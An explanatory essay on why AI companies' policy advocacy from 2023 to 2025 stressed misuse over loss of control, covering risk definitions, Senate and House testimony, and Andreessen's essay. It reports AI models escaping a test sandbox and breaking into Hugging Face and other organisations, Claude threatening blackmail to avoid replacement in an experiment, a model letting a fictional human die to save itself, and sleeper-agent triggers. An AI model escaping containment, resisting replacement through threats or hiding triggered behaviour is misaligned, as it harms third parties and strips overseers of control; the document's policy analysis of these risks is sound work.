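# Why the AI industry's policy advocacy stressed misuse over loss of control, 2023 to 2025

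## Misuse, loss of control and the groups that speak for the AI industry

Between 2023 and 2025, governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union worked on their first rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of tasks. The companies that build these systems, their investors and their trade associations took part by testifying, answering agencies' calls for comment, writing letters about bills and buying advertising. When they discussed dangers, many cited misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI by a person or state to cause harm, for example through weapons, hacking or fraud. Fewer focused on loss of control, the possibility that people become unable to direct or stop AI systems.

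Some critics dispute this description and say the industry overemphasizes the risk of human extinction. Much of the industry's advocacy also mentions no AI danger.

### What the terms mean

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2025), published in January 2025, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on whole societies, such as job losses). Governments set up this scientific review after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. Malicious use, which most policy documents call misuse, covers faked images and voices, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. A case belongs in this category only if someone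 intends harm. If a person falls ill after following a chatbot's bad medical advice, that is a malfunction, because nobody meant the harm.

Loss of control is one of the malfunctions, alongside unreliable answers and bias. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with nobody having a clear way to get control back. The second condition excludes a chatbot that insults its user or an agent that deletes the wrong files, because people can still switch it off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition, uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts in both years thought the outcome could be as bad as human extinction.

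Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active kind, AI systems work against the people overseeing them, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to hand over more than they otherwise would. Researchers have given most of their attention to the active kind, and the 2026 edition covers the passive kind only in a footnote and partly in its discussion of human autonomy. This matters for lobbying because passive loss of control results from many ordinary business decisions, so there is no criminal to prosecute or rogue system to shut down.

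Misalignment differs from loss of control, though people often confuse the two. An AI system is misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intended. In a standard example, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin that always sat in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system went to the old spot and ignored the coin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a misaligned system may still be under control if the safety measures around it hold. Misalignment is therefore one possible cause of loss of control, but many misaligned systems never lead to it.

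Misuse and loss of control also overlap. A person could order a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later commands, and Bengio and colleagues thought that, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person might be enough to cause loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems as another possible cause. A lobbyist's warning about "bad actors" setting an AI loose therefore concerns both dangers and shouldn't be classified as a warning about misuse alone.

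In 2025 the experts disagreed about how likely loss of control is. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. They agreed that the systems of the day could not cause it. A year later the disagreement remained, and the 2026 edition attributed it to differing expectations about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against their overseers, and where people will deploy them. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) could not work alone for long enough to pose the risk. Events in July 2026, described below, cast some doubt on that judgement.

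Uuk and colleagues scored 19 studies on how well each experiment measured what it was supposed to measure. The studies covered eight properties that an uncontrollable system might need, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-copying. The team's overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality rather than a probability. Deception had the broadest support, while the only two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. None of the 19 scored high on whether its results would carry over to the real world, and the team doubts that anyone could responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, so the modest verdict runs against his employer's interest.

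The team also concludes that risks with simple chains of cause and effect, such as misuse, will tend to look better proven than loss of control, even where the danger is comparable. A government that demands the same standard of proof for every risk will therefore lean towards addressing misuse, regardless of lobbying.

### The same break-in, with and without a criminal

A criminal has used an AI model to help exploit a flaw in a company's software, use stolen credentials and copy data from its servers. An AI agent has also carried out this kind of attack on a company that nobody had told it to attack.

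The criminal case came to light in 2025. *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, describes a hacker who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to pick targets, write malicious code, sort stolen files and decide how much ransom to demand. There were at least 17 victims, and Gizmodo reported that they included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. The ransom demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000.

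In the agent case, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment whose only link to the outside ran through third-party software. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reconstructs what followed. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Within weeks Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during similar tests.

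Blame is simple in the criminal case because the hacker intentionally got into computers without permission, which the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the OpenAI models' actions would probably fall under the same prohibition if a human had performed them, but no individual operator directed them. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system. Cohen and colleagues suggest recklessness as the test, since a company that switches off safeguards and leaves a hacking model connected to a network may have disregarded a known risk. However, the clause they rely on covers someone who *intentionally* gains access and then recklessly causes damage, and it is far from obvious that anyone at OpenAI intended to get into Hugging Face. Commentators disagree about whether to call the episode rogue AI or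 human hubris. In civil suits, courts could divide responsibility among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent and the user who gave it a task, according to Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

The evidence is also found in different places. A criminal has a motive and leaves ransom notes, victims who complain and an account with a history. With the agents, the decisive records were in the developers' files. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not identify its models as the source until July 21. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). By its own account, Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had found all three break-ins by the next day. Two of the three organisations had not noticed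 anything and might never have known without the company's search.

Even complete logs leave it unclear whether a model was misaligned. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some of them connected. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions described a closed practice network may be doing what its testers asked. The episode would then be an accident, with no misuse and perhaps no misalignment.

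The usual response to misuse is to act against the misuser. When Anthropic caught North Korean operators using Claude to win remote jobs at technology firms, it banned the accounts, improved its detection tools and passed the details to the authorities (Security Boulevard, *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks*, 2025). In the agent case there was no outside account to ban. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and notified the organisations. Any further remedy, such as rules for containing tests, outside inspection or lawsuits, has to act on the developer. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without proof of fault, so a plaintiff would have to prove negligence, which is hard while nobody agrees on what careful practice looks like. Mishcon de Reya raises the question of a new offence of negligently or recklessly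 releasing a system that can do real harm.

US policy at the time was better suited to criminal misuse of AI than to loss of control. Five weeks before the sandbox escape, President Trump had ordered the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer".

The July 2026 incidents are the nearest real cases of loss of control, but they came after the 2023 to 2025 period. None was loss of control in the full sense, and Anthropic ended its tests the day it saw the problem. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented". During the 2023 to 2025 period, lobbyists could point to actual victims of misuse, but their evidence for loss of control was laboratory experiments and theoretical arguments.

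### Framing, and three questions for any document

Framing means choosing which aspects of a problem to stress, and so suggesting who causes it and what should be done, without necessarily saying anything false. After the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for broad access to AI for defenders everywhere. OpenAI sells access to models that it keeps closed, while Hugging Face distributes open ones, and each drew the lesson that suited its business from the same facts. Delangue also said that his company had long believed this, which may well be true, since a company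 can sincerely hold a view that suits its business.

A reader can identify the frame of a testimony, letter or advertisement by asking which harms it names, who or what it presents as their cause, and what government action it calls for.

Groups that name the same harm and culprit do not always propose the same remedy. Public Citizen named a harm from misuse and blamed a hacker, but used the case to demand regulation of AI. Trump's order named much the same harm and the same sort of culprit, and its remedy on this point was prosecution. A document that mentions only misuse can therefore still support strict rules for developers, so counting mentions of bioweapons or hackers will not show what a company wanted. The remedy has to be read separately, and may be a duty on developers to test their models, a rule about what people do with AI (use-based regulation), or no new rule at all.

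"Safety", "national security" and "catastrophic risk" can refer to a terrorist's use of AI or to an uncontrollable machine, so they count as neither misuse nor loss of control unless the text specifies a cause. Omissions matter too, because a submission about tax credits and power lines that mentions no danger still directs the agency's attention to those subjects.

### Who speaks for the industry

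Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money mainly by selling access to models that stay on their own servers or by building them into their products. Rules on training and testing affect these companies first. They therefore have reason to resist such rules, but also to welcome some of them, since a rich company can pay compliance costs that a smaller rival could not afford. Meta, by contrast, released its main models during these years as open-weight, so anyone could download, run and modify them. It had more to lose from any law holding a developer responsible for what strangers do with a modified copy.

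IBM and Microsoft sell software and computing services to banks, hospitals, manufacturers and governments. Their customers want to know who is liable when an AI product goes wrong, and the two companies want clear rules that preferably don't put the liability on suppliers. IBM's own models are comparatively small, so a law covering only the largest models would have little effect on it. Microsoft's interests are harder to classify because it is also a major investor in OpenAI and resells its models.

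Andreessen Horowitz is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups. Many start-ups build on models that others trained, often open-weight ones. The firm gains when start-ups can enter the market cheaply, and it loses if the law restricts open-weight models or demands paperwork that only large companies can afford.

Trade associations lobby for their members. The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every kind, most of which use AI but do not build it. BSA (the Software Alliance) represents makers of business software, including Microsoft and IBM. TechNet, a network of technology executives, lobbies in state capitals as well as Washington. Chamber of Progress, which technology companies fund, presents itself as centre-left and so has an audience among Democrats. An association needs positions that all its members can accept, so it is unlikely to take a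 detailed position on loss of control.

Two coalitions formed in 2023 to deal specifically with AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July to work on safety research and common practices for the most advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In December, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with several dozen companies, universities and research organizations to promote open development of AI.

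The groups' memberships overlap heavily. Microsoft belongs to BSA and the Frontier Model Forum and also lobbies under its own name. Meta helped start the AI Alliance and later joined the Forum, whose founders mostly keep their best models closed. If five industry bodies write to a legislator making the same point, they may represent far fewer than five separate interests.

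## What executives told Congress and the public

Unlike a trade association, an executive who testifies speaks for one company. The executive also has to answer lawmakers' questions, so testimony sometimes includes things that a written submission left out.

### Altman before the Senate, May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified with him, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of how the industry builds AI.

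Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), dealt mostly with what users might do and what the software might get wrong. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest model, outside experts had tried to get it to produce false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons. The company's rules banned malware, fraud and high-volume political campaigning. It offered its strongest models only through its own services, which let it spot abuse and act on it. Altman admitted that OpenAI could not foresee every abuse or failure, mainly because the systems were "still human-directed", meaning that they try to follow whatever instructions people give them.

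One sentence in Altman's testimony touches on autonomy, where he says that OpenAI had arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether GPT-4 could carry out "certain autonomous actions". The testers checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help, according to the technical report cited in that sentence, but the testimony leaves this out. Altman suggested that the government consider licensing or registering models above a certain level of capability. Those rules would apply to developers, including OpenAI, although nearly all the dangers he had described came from users.

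According to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, read out a line at the hearing in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal supposed that Altman had been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own worst nightmare. The line comes from a 2015 blog post, where Altman explained that such a machine might wipe people out through indifference while it pursued some other goal. Altman did not correct the senator. He talked about employment and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus then pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the subcommittee what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he still did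 not say how.

Altman raised loss of control later in the hearing. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, and to say what rules they would impose. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". His example was a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. Kennedy's scenario was about people using AI to kill, so Altman brought up the escaping model without being asked about it. Kennedy requested the details in writing, then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules.

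Altman's other answers were mixed. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which abilities should bring a model under the licensing rules, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told another senator that licensing was meant less for current models than for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, kept a list of the dangers he had heard about: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation and damage to elections. It did not include biological weapons or models escaping human control. Near the end, Altman said it had been right to concentrate on current risks but asked the senators to spend time on what more capable systems would bring.

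He passed up two clear openings to discuss loss of control, but he also gave the most concrete description of it that anyone offered that day. The written statement is mainly about misuse, but the hearing as a whole covered both misuse and loss of control.

Montgomery's testimony doesn't fit well under either misuse or loss of control. She listed bias, misinformation, misuse and harmful content, and she returned most often to discrimination and elections. She blamed companies that deploy AI carelessly. She told the senators that "AI is just a tool" and that the systems were "within our control today". She wanted rules based on how AI is used, which IBM called precision regulation. When Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new AI agency, she said she didn't think so. She allowed that some systems might "potentially" need a licence.

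### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, and two senior Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign and publicly disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed such fears in an essay a week later.

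The list of signatures is evidence against the view that the leading companies hid the worst case from the public. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

It is hard to say, however, which danger the signatories had in mind. The sentence calls for making a harm a priority but doesn't specify its cause or propose any particular measure. A month later, the Center's researchers published an overview of catastrophic AI risks that covered malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI. An executive could have signed sincerely with an engineered plague in mind. The Center had deliberately kept the text short to open up discussion among people who disagreed about the details.

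### Amodei, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amodei was more specific when he testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on July 25, 2023. He said that bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present, that large-scale misuse would come within two or three years, and that the danger of highly autonomous systems threatening humanity was further off. He spent most of his time on large-scale misuse because he thought it was both severe and near.

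Amodei's evidence was a study that Anthropic had conducted over about six months with biosecurity specialists. Making a biological weapon requires some knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks or with a search engine. The AI tools of 2023 could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from the pace of improvement, Amodei warned that AI might supply all of them within two to three years, which would let many more people attempt an attack. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips and the models themselves, require testing before release, and fund better ways of measuring what models can do. The other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, spoke at more length about systems that escape human control.

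Amodei's reasons were not obviously self-serving. Legislators have more reason to spend time on a danger two years away than on one with no date, and the testing he wanted would have burdened his own company. But he listed loss of control last, and a senator with a few minutes for questions was likely to begin with the risks he listed first.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same subcommittee on September 12, 2023, that he supported licensing for the most advanced models and steps to keep criminals from getting access to them. He also wanted "safety brakes" that would let people slow or switch off AI that runs critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. Microsoft's customers include operators of such infrastructure. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, sat on the same panel and told the senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. He said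 people would always decide how much decision-making power to give AI models. He was content with existing law and stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors. The two companies, which do a great deal of business with each other, thus disagreed on whether control was a problem.

### Altman returns, May 2025

Altman next testified to Congress on May 8, 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, predicted that OpenAI would reach AGI during President Trump's term and said that AGI would fall short of its potential "unless it's safe". He mentioned "new risk areas" without saying what they were, but described at length the danger that an authoritarian version of AI might prevail over an American one. He wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and that the country needed far more chips, energy and data centres. OpenAI had made similar arguments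 in a submission to the White House that March.

*Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, noted that Altman's 2025 testimony did not refer to AI safety, a subject he had raised dozens of times in 2023. That slightly overstates the change, since his written testimony does contain a short passage on safety. The more telling difference is that it also leaves out misuse, with no mention of the weapons, fraud and disinformation that were staples of his 2023 statement. In 2023 Altman had presented keeping the best models on OpenAI's servers as a way to catch abusers, but in 2025 he wrote that the company wanted to "open source very capable models".

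Altman's proposed remedies had also changed. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that he called it "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release, which is close to what he had proposed to Kennedy two years earlier. He favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the industry needed the government's standards institute, NIST, to help set standards. According to the committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the other three executives on the panel said yes, and Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

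The setting explains some of this. The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race", and the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, used his opening remarks to attack the Biden administration for casting AI as dangerous. He added that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Altman began by saying that the chairman's remarks inspired him. He had also raised the worry about China before. In 2023, when a senator asked what could go wrong with an AI agency, the first danger he named was that it might slow American companies and let China get ahead.

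### Clark and the House committee on China, June 2025

Seven weeks later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified to a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) covers misuse and accidents in separate sections of about equal length. On misuse, he said that a model that improves at science also improves at "the dangerous parts of science", such as biological weapons.

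On accidents, Clark described an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, a job as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major developer did similar things when tested, but that the setting was extreme and nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. The experiment is evidence of misalignment in a laboratory, where people remained in control throughout.

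Clark then used both dangers to make arguments about China. He said American companies tested their models and added safeguards, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not. He wrote of the blackmail problem that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". His first recommendation was therefore to keep advanced chips out of China. He also asked Congress to fund testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models, and wanted the tests to cover behaviour like the blackmail as well as threats to national security.

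The testimony's long addendum has headings for export controls, testing, government adoption, DeepSeek and energy, but none for accidents. It covers misuse in far more detail. On 24 expert questions about biological weapons, DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused to answer 4, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12, only about half. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring dangerous pathogens, R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80. On those figures Claude was usually the more knowledgeable model, and the complaint about DeepSeek was that it would answer almost anyone. In *Questions for the Record*, a set of follow-up answers dated September 10, Clark (2025) acknowledged that the R1 models did not create materially new national security risks.

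The committee members pushed the discussion towards loss of control. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, records that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army. He then asked Clark about another Anthropic experiment, and Clark confirmed that a model had let a fictional human die to save itself. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail should worry him. "You shouldn't be worried", Clark replied, because the companies did this research and published it. But he added that a model could hide a "sleeper agent", harmful behaviour that starts only when the model meets a trigger phrase. He said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for it, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

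Clark was frankest when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research. Clark said nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it very occasionally tried blackmail, so developers had to work on the safety of automated research or "you will lose the race". He was more cautious about remedies. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether high-risk systems should face mandatory outside checks, Clark thought it was too early because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

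The request that Congress measure loss of control directly came from another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He wanted a classified testing programme for loss of control and weaponization, and was willing to consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems looked imminent. He also thanked one Republican for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", because he thought stronger language made the stakes clear.

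Clark was blunter outside Congress. In an October 2025 essay, he called AI a "real and mysterious creature", almost the reverse of Altman's phrase from 2023, and argued that some fear was appropriate. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would favour it. According to *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, officials there had been irritated by the company's calls for caution. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, offered an explanation for the criticism, saying that when one major company says regulation is acceptable, the others "look selfish".

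### The argument of November 2026

By late 2026 executives were publicly arguing with each other about human control of AI. On November 25 Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

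In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The executives' 2026 dispute was about passive loss of control, in which people willingly hand decisions over to AI. The industry had said little to Congress about this. Altman touched on it in 2023, when Ossoff asked about police seeking warrants based on an AI prediction and Altman answered that AI should not take away human judgment. Clark touched on it in his September 2025 answers, where he wrote that people should stay involved in high-risk decisions. He called human oversight of AI in national security work an important safeguard "at the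 present state of the technology's development". That qualification leaves open what should happen when the technology improves, which is the question the executives disagreed about.

Anthropic had testified about control more fully than its rivals, but now two of those rivals were presenting themselves as defenders of human control. A general promise to keep humans in charge commits a company to little, since it doesn't specify who would check or what would count as a breach. None of the remarks above included a proposed rule.

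### The statements side by side

| Statement | Harms named, and their cause | Action asked of government | Danger covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, written, May 2023 | Weapons information, disinformation, fraud; mostly caused by users | Licensing or registration of the most capable models | Misuse |
| Altman, spoken, May 2023 | Manipulation, biological agents, models that copy themselves; caused by users and models | Licensing agency, tests before release, audits | Both |
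| Montgomery (IBM), May 2023 | Bias, misinformation; caused by careless deployment | Rules for particular uses | Mostly neither |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction; no cause given | Priority, with no specific measure | Neither |
| Amodei (Anthropic), July 2023 | Biological weapons soon, autonomous systems later | Secure chips and models, tests before release | Both, mainly misuse |
| Smith (Microsoft), September 2023 | Criminal access, AI that nobody can stop running infrastructure | Licensing, safety brakes | Both |
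| Dally (Nvidia), September 2023 | Dismissed uncontrollable AI | Existing law, stricter licensing in high-risk sectors | Neither |
| Altman, May 2025 | Victory of authoritarian AI; caused by rival states | Infrastructure, light regulation | Neither |
| Clark (Anthropic), June 2025 | Biological weapons, blackmail by a model; caused by users, models and Chinese developers | Export controls, federal testing, faster adoption | Both, mainly misuse |
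| Altman, Wang and Amodei, November 2026 | Surrender of decisions to AI; caused by people's own choices | No specific rule | Loss of control |

Only one of the ten entries covers misuse alone. Anthropic's two testimonies also cover loss of control but lean towards misuse, mainly by giving it an earlier date or more detail. Four entries cover neither danger clearly, and three of those came from companies with quite different businesses.

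Ten statements are a small sample, and the companies did not choose it. Google and Meta sent nobody to any of the five hearings described here. Who else is on a panel also affects what witnesses say. In 2023 Marcus pointed out that Altman had not answered, but in 2025 all four witnesses were executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave.

Committees choose the subject of their hearings, and a misuse incident gives them an obvious one. In mid-November 2025 Anthropic published a 13-page report on a cyberespionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The House Homeland Security Committee then asked Amodei to testify about it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. A witness invited to discuss such an incident will almost certainly testify about misuse, even if he thinks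 another danger is greater.

Hearings also leave little time for questions. At the June 2025 hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing. The answers Clark submitted in September respond only to questions from two other members.

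## The argument for regulating uses rather than models

When Montgomery asked the Senate to regulate particular uses of AI, she was repeating a request IBM had first made more than three years earlier. Use-based regulation leaves companies free to build the models they want. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later made the fullest case for it. The firm's argument leads to an emphasis on misuse because, if AI cannot act for itself, a person is behind every harm, and the law already governs what people do.

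### IBM's precision regulation

IBM published its proposals in January 2020, the day before its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was due to lead a panel on AI at Davos. According to Fortune (2020), the company wanted rules stricter than the industry would write for itself but looser than governments might impose.

IBM (2023) was still circulating the plan after ChatGPT appeared. Under it, a company would first assess how much harm a system could do, based on the intended use, the degree of automation and how heavily the user relied on the result. Companies would have heavier duties for riskier systems, such as keeping records that an auditor could check. The plan is mostly about discrimination and unexplained decisions, and it mentions neither weapons nor loss of control.

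In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, her written statement of May 2023, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules for those products depend mainly on their use. She therefore wanted the strictest rules for uses such as credit decisions and police investigations, and called it a "serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications. But she also wanted a rule for models themselves, under which developers would disclose how their models performed and what data they had trained them on.

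Montgomery's follow-up answers that June were more protective of companies. She wrote that existing common law could settle most questions of liability (Montgomery 2023, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*). IBM also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same subject, and agencies rather than private plaintiffs to enforce the rules.

The wrench comparison proves less than Montgomery suggested. Nobody licenses wrenches, but aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers and inspect how it is built. Rules about uses can therefore apply before anyone gets hurt. IBM's proposed rules would have applied that early, since Montgomery asked for impact assessments of high-risk uses.

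By that October, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was talking about catastrophic misuse. Armitage (2023), in *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI*, quoted him as calling terrorism, bioterrorism and cyberattacks "a good topic to worry about". Krishna dismissed as "far-fetched" the idea that AI systems could conspire to attack people.

### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published his essay on June 6, 2023, three weeks after Altman's first Senate hearing and one week after the extinction statement. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that Andreessen wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

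The essay appeared on the website of his firm, which often goes by the abbreviation a16z. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI is a computer program like any other. People build it, own it and control it.
2. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but a program is not alive and has no motives. The idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is therefore a "category error", meaning that it gives one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have.
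3. People who fear this outcome cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong, so their fear is unscientific and should not shape the law.
4. Of five commonly feared risks, four are mistaken: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful speech, end employment or cause crippling inequality. The fifth is real, because AI "will make it easier for bad people to do bad things".
5. Governments cannot remove that risk by banning AI, because AI is mathematics and code that has already spread. Stopping it would take totalitarian surveillance.
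6. Hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank and creating a bioweapon are already crimes. If somebody finds a harmful use that is legal, the government can ban that use.
7. AI also helps defenders, so governments should put it to work in cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that AI has no motives. If a system can do harm that no person intended, a list of crimes that people commit will not cover that harm. The claim that nobody can stop code from spreading does not depend on AI lacking motives, and someone who feared rogue AI could accept that claim and be more worried as a result.

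Andreessen wrote that the "single greatest risk", above misuse, was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the West would not. On that view, any rule that slows American developers is dangerous.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, then insists that AI is only code and wants nothing. A defender could reply that the tutor only behaves as if it were patient, but then an AI could also behave destructively without feeling anything.

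The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a rebuttal in *Dwarkesh Podcast* a week after Andreessen's essay. He wrote that the claim that people will completely control any system they build is "obviously false", and that a hacker like Andreessen should know it. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, criticises Andreessen for psychoanalysing the people who worry and for answering their worry only by saying that AI is not alive. That is a little unfair, since he also objected that nobody could test their claims.

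### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen used the economics phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe the people who wanted AI regulation. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was immoral, while bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competition. He also counted many paid safety researchers and ethicists as bootleggers.

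He argued that the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks then grew much larger.

Andreessen repeated the charge on a podcast that July, saying that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate A.I.* that his firm would not give examples of the companies he meant. Confino also pointed out that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which, like his firm, stood to gain if lawmakers left open-weight models alone.

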